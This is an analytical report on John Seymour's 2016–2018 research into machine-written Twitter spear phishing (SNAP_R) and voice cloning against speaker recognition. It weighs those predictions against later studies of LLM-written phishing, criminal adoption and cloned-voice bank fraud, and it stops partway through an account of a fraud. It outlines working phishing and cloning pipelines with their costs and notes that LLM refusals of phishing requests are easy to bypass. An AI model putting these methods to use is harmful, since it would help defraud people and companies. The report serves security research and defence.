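# John Seymour's 2016–2018 warnings about AI phishing and voice impersonation, and how they held up

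## What Seymour built and what he predicted, 2016 to 2018

John Seymour is a data scientist who worked at ZeroFOX, a social media security company, and later at the software company Salesforce. In 2016 he and his ZeroFOX colleague Philip Tully built a program that wrote phishing posts aimed at individual Twitter users. In 2018 he and Azeem Aqil, a security engineer at Salesforce, used synthetic speech to get past software that recognises voices. Both pairs presented their work at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas, and warned that criminals could do the same.

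Phishing is sending a message that poses as trustworthy to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a secret or send money. In generic phishing, many people get the same message. In spear phishing, the sender writes the message for one person, using facts about them. Researchers usually compare the two by click rate, the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient opened. Click rate does not measure stolen passwords or money, since many people who open a link go no further.

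### Reach against success

Generic phishing takes almost no effort per recipient, but few recipients fall for it. Spear phishing works more often, but somebody has to research each target and write to them. Seymour told MIT Technology Review that this takes tens of minutes per person (*This AI Will Craft Tweets That You'll Never Know Are Spam*, 2016). Seymour and Tully set out to combine the reach of generic phishing with the success rate of spear phishing in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (2016), the white paper for their Black Hat talk. Their slides for the talk give success rates of 5 to 14% for generic phishing (little effort), 45% for spear phishing (a lot of effort), and above 30% for their own program (very little effort).

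The 45% is a weak benchmark. It comes from a study of account theft at Google, *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, by Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014). For one part of the study, they took 100 Google Forms that criminals had turned into phishing pages and divided the number of forms submitted by the number of page views. The average was 13.78%, and the rates ranged from 3% to 45%. So the 45% describes only the most successful page, it counts submissions by people who had already reached that page, and the sample wasn't of spear phishing. Seymour and Tully (2018) left the figure out of their short research paper on the work, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, and cited the average. In 2016, nobody in this discussion had a sound measurement of how much better a handwritten spear phish does than a generic one, although the whole case for automating spear phishing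 depends on that gap.

### How SNAP_R worked

They called the program SNAP_R, for Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance. Writing it took them about two months, according to Computerworld.

SNAP_R chose its targets from a list of Twitter usernames. Twitter would quickly have closed an account that sent links to everybody, so Seymour and Tully wanted only people who were likely to click or unusually valuable to an attacker. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides a collection into a fixed number of groups (here three) by repeatedly assigning each item to the group whose average it most resembles. They clustered users by data such as follower counts, the age of the account and whether the user had changed the default settings. They picked the group whose users had many followers, many posts, old accounts and profile texts with company names or titles like "CEO".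 The groups were well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that score doesn't measure whether one group clicks more than another, and Seymour and Tully published no click rates for the groups they passed over.

Next the program looked for a topic by counting the words in the target's recent posts, dropping common ones such as prepositions, and keeping the most frequent of the rest. More elaborate methods did no better. The personalisation (fitting a message to facts known about its recipient) was limited, since the text of a typical SNAP_R post drew on one subject the person often mentioned.

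SNAP_R then passed the topic to one of two text generators. One was a Markov model, which generates each word based only on the word before it. It estimates the probability P(next word | current word) by counting which words follow which in its training text. If the phrase "the cat in the hat" is common in that text, then "the" leads to "cat" about as often as to "hat", and the model may produce "the cat in the cat in the hat", because at the second "the" it has no record of the first. SNAP_R could train such a model in seconds on the target's recent posts. The model therefore worked in any language the target wrote in, but it did badly with people who had posted little.

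The other generator was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence in order and carries a memory from word to word. At each step, learned weights determine how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to add and how much of the result to use in predicting the next word, so a word early in the sentence can still influence one near the end. Seymour and Tully trained theirs on more than two million tweets. This took five and a half days on an Amazon machine rented at 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total. They trained it once and then gave it a new topic for each target.

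Finally, SNAP_R sorted the target's past posts by hour of the day and sent its own post at a random minute within the busiest hour. Each post opened with the target's username, so that few other people would see it, and carried a shortened link unique to that person. The links led harmlessly to Google's home page and let the two researchers count how many targets clicked.

### Why Twitter

Seymour and Tully chose Twitter largely because neither generator wrote good English. Tweets were then limited to 140 characters, which left little room for mistakes, and readers were used to clumsy grammar. Shortened links were normal there, so a link that hid its destination aroused no suspicion. Twitter also let programs read users' posts and publish replies automatically. Tully added, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise*, that people trusted their social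 networks and had reasons to share personal details on them. MIT Technology Review reported that some recipients of SNAP_R's posts wrote back to say the link seemed broken and ask for it again.

Seymour and Tully contrasted their results with those of Honey-Phish, an earlier program by Robbie Gallagher, a security engineer at the software company Atlassian. Honey-Phish automatically answered scam emails to try to get the scammers to click a link that would reveal their location. It wrote its replies with a Markov model trained on posts from Reddit's personal finance forum. In their white paper, Seymour and Tully write that 2 phishers responded to 41 emails, and they attribute the low number of responses to English that did not look human. Those 2 responses were clicks, a rate of 4.9%, according to Hackaday's *Shmoocon 2016 Phishing for the Phishers* (2016). In *Where Do the Phishers Live?*,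 Gallagher later reported 14 clicks from about 355 exchanges, or roughly 4%.

The contrast fits the idea that weak text does better in tweets than in emails, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Gallagher's recipients were professional swindlers, who have good reason to distrust a stranger's link, while SNAP_R's were ordinary users the program had picked because they seemed likely to click.

### The 90-user test

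Seymour and Tully first ran the whole program, including the timing, on 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. After two hours, the click rate was 17%. After two days, they estimated it at between 30% and 66%.

The range is wide because it is unclear how many of the visitors were people. Google's link shortener had recorded a visit to every one of the 90 links, but some visitors were certainly machines, since social networks and other services send automated crawlers to check new links. For 27 links, or 30%, the records showed that the visitor had come through t.co, Twitter's own link service, and Seymour and Tully counted these visitors as people. Another 36% of the links had visits from countries where they thought such crawlers were unlikely to operate, which brings the total to 66%. The 30% figure is the better one to use because it has decent evidence behind it, while the 66% figure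 depends on a guess about where crawlers run. With only 90 people, chance alone could move the 30% figure by about ten percentage points either way.

Even 30% is well above the 5 to 14% that Seymour and Tully quoted for generic phishing. They credited both the risks specific to social media and their "highly personalized" messages. The test could not separate these two causes because nobody sent a generic tweet to a comparable set of #cat users. The high rate might come from the medium, the selection of active users, the timing, the topic word or any mixture of them. In the white paper, Seymour and Tully also mention a second measure of success, in which SNAP_R asked targets questions as a stand-in for extracting secrets, but they report no results for it.

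### The two-hour contest

In the second test, SNAP_R competed for two hours against Thomas Fox-Brewster, a Forbes writer named in Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The counts below are from Seymour and Tully's 2018 paper, and the last row is derived from them.

| | Human | SNAP_R |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 129 | 819 |
| Posts per minute | 1.075 | 6.85 |
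| Clicks, at most | 49 | 275 |
| Clicks per person targeted | 38% | 34% |

SNAP_R got 5.6 times as many clicks because it sent 6.3 times as many posts. It got slightly fewer clicks per post, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Seymour and Tully wrote that their model could "outperform humans manually performing the same task", which is true of total clicks but not of clicks per post. Seymour had been more exact two years earlier, when he told Computerworld that the method was "slightly less effective but it's dramatically more efficient".

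There is some doubt about the human's score. The 2016 slides by Seymour and Tully give about 200 targets for the same 49 clicks, which would be a rate of about 25% and would put SNAP_R ahead on both counts. The figure of 129 seems the better one, because it is exact and because Gizmodo has it too. (Gizmodo also credited the machine with a substantially better conversion rate, which its own numbers contradict.)

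The contest was also an imperfect test of machine-made against handmade spear phishing. Fox-Brewster pasted ready-made messages under different hashtags, so he was targeting groups rather than individuals. SNAP_R ran without its timing feature, and Seymour and Tully noted that leaving this out drastically lowers the click rate. Canned messages aimed at a group seem to have done about as well as machine-written ones with a personal topic. A simple script could have pasted Fox-Brewster's messages as fast as SNAP_R posted its own, though Twitter might have caught hundreds of identical posts sooner. The gain in volume came from automation in general, and the contest gives no reason to credit the neural network with it.

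### The 2018 voice experiment

By 2018 Seymour had moved to Salesforce, and his research had shifted from text to speech. In *Your Voice is My Passport*, Seymour and Aqil (2018) asked whether cheap voice cloning could defeat speaker recognition, which is software that determines who is speaking. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce synthetic speech that sounds like them. Seymour and Aqil were mainly concerned with voice authentication, where a company lets someone into an account because their voice matches a stored sample. The broker Charles Schwab did this over the telephone with a fixed phrase. Apple and Google used speaker recognition to wake their assistants, but Seymour and Aqil had never seen either company call it authentication.

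They limited themselves to what an ordinary attacker could do with a commodity server, days or weeks of work and no doctorate in data science. In the recording of *Your Voice is My Passport* from DEF CON, a second Las Vegas conference that week, they describe two methods.

The quick method used Lyrebird, a company whose website built a synthetic voice for anyone who read 30 set sentences aloud. Seymour and Aqil enrolled their own voices with Siri and a public beta of Microsoft's speaker recognition service, then played the systems a synthetic version of the passphrase. This worked with Seymour's voice but not Aqil's. On stage they showed the Microsoft service rejecting Aqil's real voice and accepting Seymour's synthetic one, so it could at least distinguish between the two men. They did not test Schwab or any bank, and an attacker would be unlikely to persuade a victim to read 30 sentences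 aloud.

The harder method needed no cooperation. They took recordings of Seymour's public talks from YouTube and transcribed them by hand, because a speech model is trained on matched pairs of text and audio. After discarding applause, noise and hesitations, they had five to ten minutes of good audio, compared with the usual requirement of about 24 hours.

They made up for the shortage of training data in two steps. First, they sped up and slowed down the recordings, which changed the pitch, and used each altered copy as a new training example. Siri still recognised Seymour when they slowed his voice by about an eighth or sped it up by about a fifth, which suggested that the copies still resembled him. The copies increased the data roughly thirtyfold, to between two and a half and five hours. That was still too little, and the copies added no sounds that were missing from the original recordings.

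So they turned to transfer learning, in which a model learns first from plentiful data and then from scarce data. They trained Tacotron, an openly available speech system designed by Google, on a large public collection of another person's speech, then continued training it on Seymour's recordings. They explained that the model had already learned how text becomes speech and now had to adjust only pitch and accent. The first stage took about two days, the second took a night, and the whole project took a month.

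Tom's Guide's *Your Voice Is No Longer Your Own*, a report from the conference, instead describes the pair transcribing nothing and Seymour reading prepared text into a microphone. The recorded talk contradicts this, and the reporter may have mixed up the two methods. The difference matters because a method that works from public recordings could be used against anyone who has given a recorded speech.

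But the evidence for that method is thin. Seymour and Aqil said their cloned voice was good enough to start breaking the systems they had tried, though less consistent than Lyrebird's, but they gave no number of attempts or success rate. The synthetic voice that the Microsoft service accepted on stage was Lyrebird's. The tests covered one phone assistant and one unfinished product, with one willing target. They show that such systems could fail, but not how often a bank's would.

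### The predictions

Other specialists doubted that criminals would take up machine-written phishing soon. Mike Murray of the security company Lookout told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that he probably could not generate a good phishing email if Google's own email software could suggest only one-sentence replies. A year later Staffan Truvé of the threat-tracking firm Recorded Future told Gizmodo that the old methods still worked, so attackers had little reason to pay for new ones. Better language models would remove Murray's objection about capability, but Truvé's point about incentives would still hold unless those models were also cheap.

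Seymour and his co-authors made five claims that later evidence can test:

1. **Automation joins mass reach with spear-phishing success.** Seymour told MIT Technology Review that the approach was almost as accurate as manual spear phishing and could run "at much larger scale".
2. **Criminals will have this "in the near future".** The wording is from the 2018 paper by Seymour and Tully, who reasoned that machine learning was becoming available to everyone. Their 2016 slides had "soon". This is a claim about access, and Tully told MIT Technology Review that he did not expect widespread criminal use right away.
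3. **Social media is the natural venue.** Seymour and Tully called it an easy target that was rapidly emerging, because of its short informal posts, its shortened links and the personal data on display.
4. **Voice authentication is breakable, and spoofing will get easier.** Seymour and Aqil said an attacker needs only recordings of the target and knowledge of the passphrase. They pointed to the jump in quality between two versions of Tacotron within eight months of 2017, and to Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, who had just built a Google system that could speak in voices absent from its training data. They advised companies to treat a matching voice as a weak signal alongside other checks.
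5. **Fake voices will serve phone fraud and fake political speeches.** Seymour said they could be used for both, and for fraudulent voicemail, according to Tom's Guide. He gave no date and no estimate of scale.

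## Phishing emails written by language models

SNAP_R's text generators could produce a passable tweet but not a passable email. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on very large amounts of text and write fluently on request, can produce both without first being given examples of phishing. They can also read web pages about a person and pick out what might interest that person, whereas SNAP_R could only count words. Most LLMs refuse an explicit request for a phishing email, but researchers have found the refusals easy to bypass, because a phishing email and an honest invitation can differ only in the sender's intent.

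Mike Murray's 2016 objection that software couldn't write a good phishing email no longer holds. For Seymour and Tully's first prediction to hold, though, the emails would also have to work about as well as handwritten spear phishing, and those from early LLMs didn't. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested 112 people and found that 30 to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules about credibility and relevance.

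### A test on volunteers

Two years later, some of the same researchers reported that fully automated emails now drew clicks as often as those written by human experts. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct before sending. For the automated emails, an LLM searched the web for information about each volunteer, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Another LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote the message.

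The tie between the human experts and the LLM is limited evidence that they write equally effective phishing emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so chance alone could move each of the higher rates by nearly 20 percentage points either way. The experts also personalised their emails less, using only a broad fact such as the volunteer's field of study, while the LLM could mention recent projects and collaborators. The experts might have done better with more personalisation.

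The absolute click rates are almost certainly higher than they would be in ordinary life. The volunteers had answered flyers and emails offering a $5 gift card, stated their university and field, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They therefore expected messages from strangers about their field, and nobody had told them to look out for fraud. Their answers also helped the program find the right person online. The median click rate in companies' phishing simulations is 1.4%, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

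This affects the ratio of 54% to 12% less, since all four groups had the same expectations. But the 12% came from a spam email that the researchers took from their own inboxes and toned down until email programs accepted it. A well-written generic email would have been a harder test.

Others have repeated the 54% figure without these conditions. In a summary of its 2025 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft gave it as the click rate for AI-automated phishing. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* cites two more figures from that report, a 12% click rate for conventional phishing and a possible fifty-fold increase in profits. All three match the results of Heiding and colleagues, who had circulated a preprint before the journal version, so they very probably describe that study's volunteers rather than real attacks Microsoft observed. In April 2026, Microsoft's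 *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* described the change as "a 450% increase", but a rise from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase.

### The Braunschweig field trial

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which targeted 7,741 employees at TU Braunschweig, a German technical university, as part of its regular security training.

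Their program started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five results. One LLM extracted information about the person from each page, and a second condensed this into a profile. A third chose the most suitable of a dozen invented senders, such as a conference organiser, and a tuned version of the same model wrote an email from that sender with a link. The model needed tuning because small models often produced badly structured emails. The team tuned it on invented examples from a larger LLM, so an attacker with small models may still need some training data, but can have an LLM write it.

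Producing 4,010 emails cost $20 for searches and about $100 for computing, or roughly $0.03 per email. Each email took about 45 seconds, while Seymour had estimated that doing the work manually took tens of minutes per person.

The program found public information about 4,010 of the employees, and only they could receive a personalized email. It wrote to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher with phishing experience wrote to another 100, chosen at random, using the same information and invented senders. The researcher spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each email. Everyone else got one of two generic emails. A person wrote one, a password notice about the university's file-sharing service, and GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a survey about communication at the university.

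Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 3.9% for the generic emails, 10.0% for the LLM's spear phishing and 24.2% for the researcher's, which is 2.4 times the LLM's rate. In SNAP_R's contest, human and machine had performed almost equally well, but the journalist there had pasted ready-made messages. The researcher in Braunschweig wrote to each person individually, which makes this a much better test of handmade spear phishing. The test is limited because one expert wrote all the handmade emails and only 99 arrived, but even allowing for chance, the human rate should lie between about 16% and 33%, well above the LLM's.

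It is less clear why the LLM matched the experts in Heiding's study but did much worse than them in Czybik's. Heiding's study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than those in Czybik's, and its experts wrote less personal emails. Either difference could explain the results.

The machine is far better for an attacker who wants as many clicks as possible. Its 330 clicks cost about 30 cents each, while each of the researcher's 24 clicks took nearly half an hour of expert work. But the loss in effectiveness per email is much larger than the one Seymour reported for SNAP_R.

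### Checking the "almost triples" claim

In their abstract, Czybik and colleagues write that LLM spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. Their ratio of 2.74 compares all the personal emails, including those the researcher wrote, with all the generic ones. Excluding the personal emails the researcher wrote lowers the ratio to about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the authors work, gives 2.4 but has "three times" in its headline.

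A bigger problem is who received the generic emails. Most of those people had no public information online, and they clicked less than their colleagues did. Perhaps more of them had mailboxes they rarely opened. A fair comparison uses only people with public information, some of whom got a generic email as a control group. The rates below divide clicks by delivered emails. (The paper's 10.0% divides by emails sent.)

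| Email | All recipients | Recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing by LLM | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Generic, by LLM | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
| Generic, by a person | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |

Among comparable people, then, the LLM's spear phishing got about 1.5 times as many clicks as its generic email and 2.1 times as many as the human generic email. The first difference might be chance. The usual test for two proportions divides their difference by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

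z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of delivered emails, and p is the click rate of both groups together, 348 of 3,441. This gives z = 0.0357 / 0.0193, or about 1.85, just short of the 1.96 that researchers normally require. Against the human generic email, z is about 2.9, clearly significant. Combining the two generic emails gives a click rate of 5.9% and a ratio of about 1.8. The advantage is probably real, but closer to double than triple.

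Even that may not all come from personalisation, because the emails covered different topics. The LLM mostly wrote about conferences, seminars and collaborations, which may appeal more to university staff than a password notice or a survey. The password notice also resembled emails from earlier training sessions, so some staff had seen the trick before. Isolating the effect of personal facts would require sending the same conference invitation with and without them.

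The gain also disappeared for recipients with long profiles, who gave the program the most material. Czybik and colleagues found that 12.7% of people with short profiles and 12.1% of those with medium profiles clicked on the LLM's spear phishing. Only 6.3% of those with long profiles did, hardly more than the 5 to 6% of similar people who clicked on a generic email. Given more material, the LLMs paraphrased more and kept fewer specific facts, so the emails became less specific to the recipient. This raises doubts about SNAP_R's approach, which favoured users with long posting histories.

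Czybik and colleagues consider their click rates a lower bound for two reasons. They used small models that could run on their own hardware, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and ChatGPT wrote better profiles in a small trial with consenting people. The university had also told staff a week beforehand that phishing training was coming. Both are good reasons to expect higher click rates in real attacks, but they don't show that the ratio of clicks on personalised emails to clicks on generic ones would be higher. A warning lowers clicks on generic emails too, and staff trained to recognise familiar templates may resist those more than personal emails, which would make personalisation look more effective than it is elsewhere.

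The trial also bypassed the university's spam filter, which could have inflated the rates. The effect was probably small, because the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran them through it.

### Social media as raw material

The Braunschweig program relied on ordinary web pages. The closest successor to SNAP_R's use of social media is *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026). The researchers collected up to 20 recent posts from each of 200 public Instagram accounts and had five LLMs write 17,916 emails that exploited the users' interests, relationships, moods, locations or recent events. Ten to fifteen posts gave the models most of the usable information.

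The finished emails typically used only one or two details from the user's posts, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the LLM made up the rest. That is hardly more than SNAP_R used, but an LLM can build a plausible story around those details.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues sent none of the emails to their targets, for ethical reasons, so there are no click rates. They asked 70 people recruited online to rate a sample for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. The LLM emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. Harmless old office emails averaged about 3, slightly more suspicious than the LLM's phishing. But the raters did not know the people in the emails, so they could not notice invented details that the target would have spotted at once. The real phishing emails also came from a database of reported emails, so someone had already recognized them as phishing.

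### What criminals have adopted

The best evidence on when criminals began to use LLMs is a study by the email security company Barracuda with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, described in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The researchers ran detectors of machine-written text on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. To measure how often the detectors raised false alarms, they assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of machine-written email rose steadily after the release. By April 2025 it had reached 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.

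The 51% is a share of all spam, which includes plain advertising as well as phishing. Detectors also have trouble distinguishing emails that an LLM wrote from those it only polished. The method cannot reveal machine-written email from before ChatGPT, because it assumes there was none. Still, the rise after ChatGPT's release fits a delay of more than six years between SNAP_R and wide criminal use, or more than four years from the 2018 paper in which Seymour and Tully wrote "in the near future". It also supports Staffan Truvé's point about attackers' incentives, since a criminal in 2016 would have had to build a tool like SNAP_R but after 2022 could type a request into a chatbot.

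Criminals first used language models to write more fluently. Barracuda found that the machine-written emails had better grammar and more formal language than the human ones but were no more urgent. Some of the spam consisted of reworded versions of one message, apparently to test which got past filters and drew clicks. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails, not changing their strategies. The machine-written share was much smaller in business email compromise, which usually requires some knowledge of the victim's company.

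Measurements of personalisation in real attacks are poor, partly because people disagree about what counts as spear phishing. An earlier Barracuda report, cited by Czybik and colleagues, put spear phishing at 0.1% of phishing emails. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues classified 3,937 of 6,000 reported phishing emails (66%) as spear phishing, but judged only 8.6% of those, about 340, to be personalised, meaning that they contained details such as names, specific interests or recent activities. Those emails were personalised as SNAP_R's messages were, but people may have written many of them. The sample starts in September 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

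*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on LLM phishing, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. This figure is higher than Barracuda's, but the two could be compatible if the report covers later or different email. "Signs of AI use" is also a loose standard, and meeting it would not show that the emails were personalized.

Until a disruption campaign in March 2026, criminals could also reach a mass audience by subscribing to Tycoon2FA, a service that, according to Microsoft, produced tens of millions of phishing emails a month. It also helped customers get past multifactor authentication, the extra login step that makes a stolen password less useful. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service fell by 92% after the disruption. A better email gets more clicks,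 but a service like this turns more of those clicks into stolen accounts, so it may well have been the better investment.

Records from Anthropic give weak support to the same conclusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the period. But the study included only accounts whose activity could be described in detail, and it counted users rather than messages. It may also have missed criminals who asked only for a polite business email, since they could go unnoticed and never be banned.

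Barracuda's measurements end in April 2025. LLMs have improved considerably since then, and automated personalisation costs almost nothing, so criminals may now use it much more than these studies indicate.

### Where phishing went

Seymour and Tully's third prediction treated social media as the natural venue for such attacks. SNAP_R used Google's goo.gl link shortener, which stopped accepting new links in 2019, and free access for programs that read users' posts, which Twitter ended in 2023. Such attacks are still possible because an attacker can pay for access, collect posts through a browser, as Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues did, or use another link service.

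Attackers who use LLMs no longer need Twitter to hide bad writing. They can send well-written emails instead and target work accounts and invoices. Email remains a major channel for phishing, and Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes attackers moving from email to text messages and calls, where the median click rate in simulations was 2%, compared with 1.4% for email, a relative difference of 40%. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, reported that phishing by text message rose 40% and phishing by voice call rose 20% between the first and second quarters of 2026 (APWG, 2026).

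## Cloned voices in bank logins and phone fraud

Seymour and Aqil's method for cloning a voice from public recordings needed new transcripts and a night of training for each victim. Jia and colleagues had already built a Google system that needed neither and could imitate a person from a few seconds of speech.

### Copying a voice from a few seconds of audio

The system consists of three neural networks, which the Google team trained separately. The one that made the difference is the speaker encoder, which turns a recording into a list of 256 numbers describing the voice, whatever the words. The team trained it on 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people. This required no transcripts, only labels showing which recordings came from the same person. Training pushed the lists for one person's recordings closer together and the lists for different people further apart. The measure of closeness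 for two lists a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.

The list then goes to a synthesizer, a version of Tacotron, which turns written text into a chart of how strong each pitch should be at each moment. Because the synthesizer uses the list at every step, the same text produces a different chart for each voice. The last network turns the chart into sound. The synthesizer needs training on transcribed speech, but that speech can come from other people. To copy a new voice, an attacker only has to run a clip of it through the encoder.

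Jia and colleagues trained the encoder to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, which is the same task speaker recognition software performs. A cloning system of this type therefore copies roughly the features that a voice login checks.

The first clones sounded natural but were not close likenesses. In the cleaner of two test collections, listeners rated how similar a clone was to a real recording of the same person, and the average was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25. Jia and colleagues also reported that the clones were easy to distinguish from real voices.

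That system could produce a voice from five seconds of audio, but fooling voice-recognition software takes somewhat more. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) used a free public version of the system against such software. Their success rate rose with the number of clips they had of the target and levelled off before ten clips, or between half a minute and two minutes of speech. When they added background noise to the clips, success fell to zero even at the lowest level they tried. Speech synthesis has improved a great deal since 2021, so current tools are unlikely to need more audio and may cope better with noise.

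### Tests on voice logins

Prediction 4 was that voice authentication is breakable and that spoofing would get easier. Wenger and colleagues tested it on far more voices than the two that Seymour and Aqil had used. Against Resemblyzer, an open-source recognition program, between 50% and 100% of their clones succeeded, depending on the collection of speakers. They suspect that the 100% arose partly because Resemblyzer's developers had trained it towards the same mathematical objective as the cloning tool's encoder. The results for three commercial products are probably more informative:

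| Product | Cloned samples accepted | People with at least one sample accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 21.5–29.5% | 62.5% |
| WeChat | about 22% | 9 of 14 |
| Amazon Alexa | 62% | 14 of 14 |

The last column is the basis for Wenger and colleagues' main finding that a few attempts are enough to mimic about 60% of speakers. A single attempt on Azure or WeChat usually failed, but this gave WeChat's users little protection because the app, which handles payments, allowed six voice attempts a day. All six cloned samples worked for one of the 14 participants, and none worked for five.

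Alexa's high rate is weaker evidence about cloning, because Alexa sometimes also gave access to a different person's real voice. The most direct test was a command asking Alexa who was speaking, and a cloned voice giving that command worked for only 5 of the 14.

Success also varied a lot between speakers, as in Seymour and Aqil's work. In one dataset, Azure accepted 47% of the samples imitating women and 8% of those imitating men.

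Recognition software had improved in the meantime. Wenger and colleagues repeated an attack from 2015 with an older synthesis program. The attack still fooled older recognition systems more than 90% of the time, but Azure accepted at most 11% of the synthesized samples and Resemblyzer accepted none. Spoofing got easier only because synthesis improved faster than the defences.

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own bank account with a synthetic voice from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Unlike the products above, his target was a bank's telephone line. The test showed that a real bank's system could accept a clone, which Seymour and Aqil had left as an open question. Cox could make clean recordings of his voice and knew the account's details, whereas a thief would have to obtain both.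 Wenger and colleagues note that a human impersonator had already got past the voice login at HSBC, so even software was not strictly necessary.

### Voice logins in 2026

Major retail banks and the tax authority HMRC still use voice identification, according to *When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, an analysis from BISI, a British security institute. The analysis also describes a shift away from voice as the main proof of identity. It is unclear how many banks still accept a matching voice as a caller's only proof of identity.

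The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that roughly one banking call in 750 was potentially fraudulent. These figures are hard to interpret because the rise could have started from very few attacks, better detection would also raise the count, and a suspicious call may not lead to a successful login. The journal adds that such attacks are not yet universal and that many observers expect them to become a major concern by 2030.

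Amazon closed its caller identification service, Amazon Connect Voice ID, to new customers in May 2025 and scheduled the end of support for May 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a fraud consultant who blames the closure on Amazon's own lack of skill and investment. Amazon also directed its customers to another voice security company, which suggests it still considered the approach viable despite voice cloning.

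The current advice to banks is close to Seymour and Aqil's 2018 recommendation to treat a matching voice as a weak signal alongside other checks. According to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, banks are working on combining voice with a PIN or a security question and adding software that detects synthetic speech. A PIN helps because a recording of someone's voice does not reveal it. Detection software is a less certain safeguard. Wenger and colleagues tested two of the best defences available in 2021, one meant to prevent cloning and one to detect it, and found that neither worked reliably.

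### Why people believe a cloned voice

A caller who wants an employee to send money has to fool a person rather than a voice-recognition program, and people who listen carefully detect clones fairly well. Wenger and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 200 Americans and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When one recording was a clone of a stranger's voice, 50% correctly answered no, 33% were unsure and 17% answered yes. For clones of Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, whose voices most participants knew, 80% correctly answered no.

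The researchers then tested people who were not listening for fakes. They invited 14 computer science students to a video call about voice assistants, with the cameras off. One interviewer spoke normally, while the other played sentences in a cloned voice. All 14 students answered the questions played in the cloned voice, opened a web page when asked and gave their student ID numbers.

The clone wasn't very good, and the researchers told ten of the students that the second interviewer was ill to explain the odd sound. Only the four students who had not heard this excuse later said that something had seemed off, and they had complied too. Some said that it would have been rude to comment, or that they trusted the call because it came through their own department and a real person was obviously present. Half of the students did not know either interviewer's voice, so the setting probably persuaded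 them more than the likeness did. A student number is also much less sensitive than a bank transfer.

### Four frauds

The largest frauds reportedly involving cloned voices also relied on the circumstances of the call. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. He then got a phone call from someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm and confirmed the instruction. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million ($108 million) to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, and authorities in three countries helped recover about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing.

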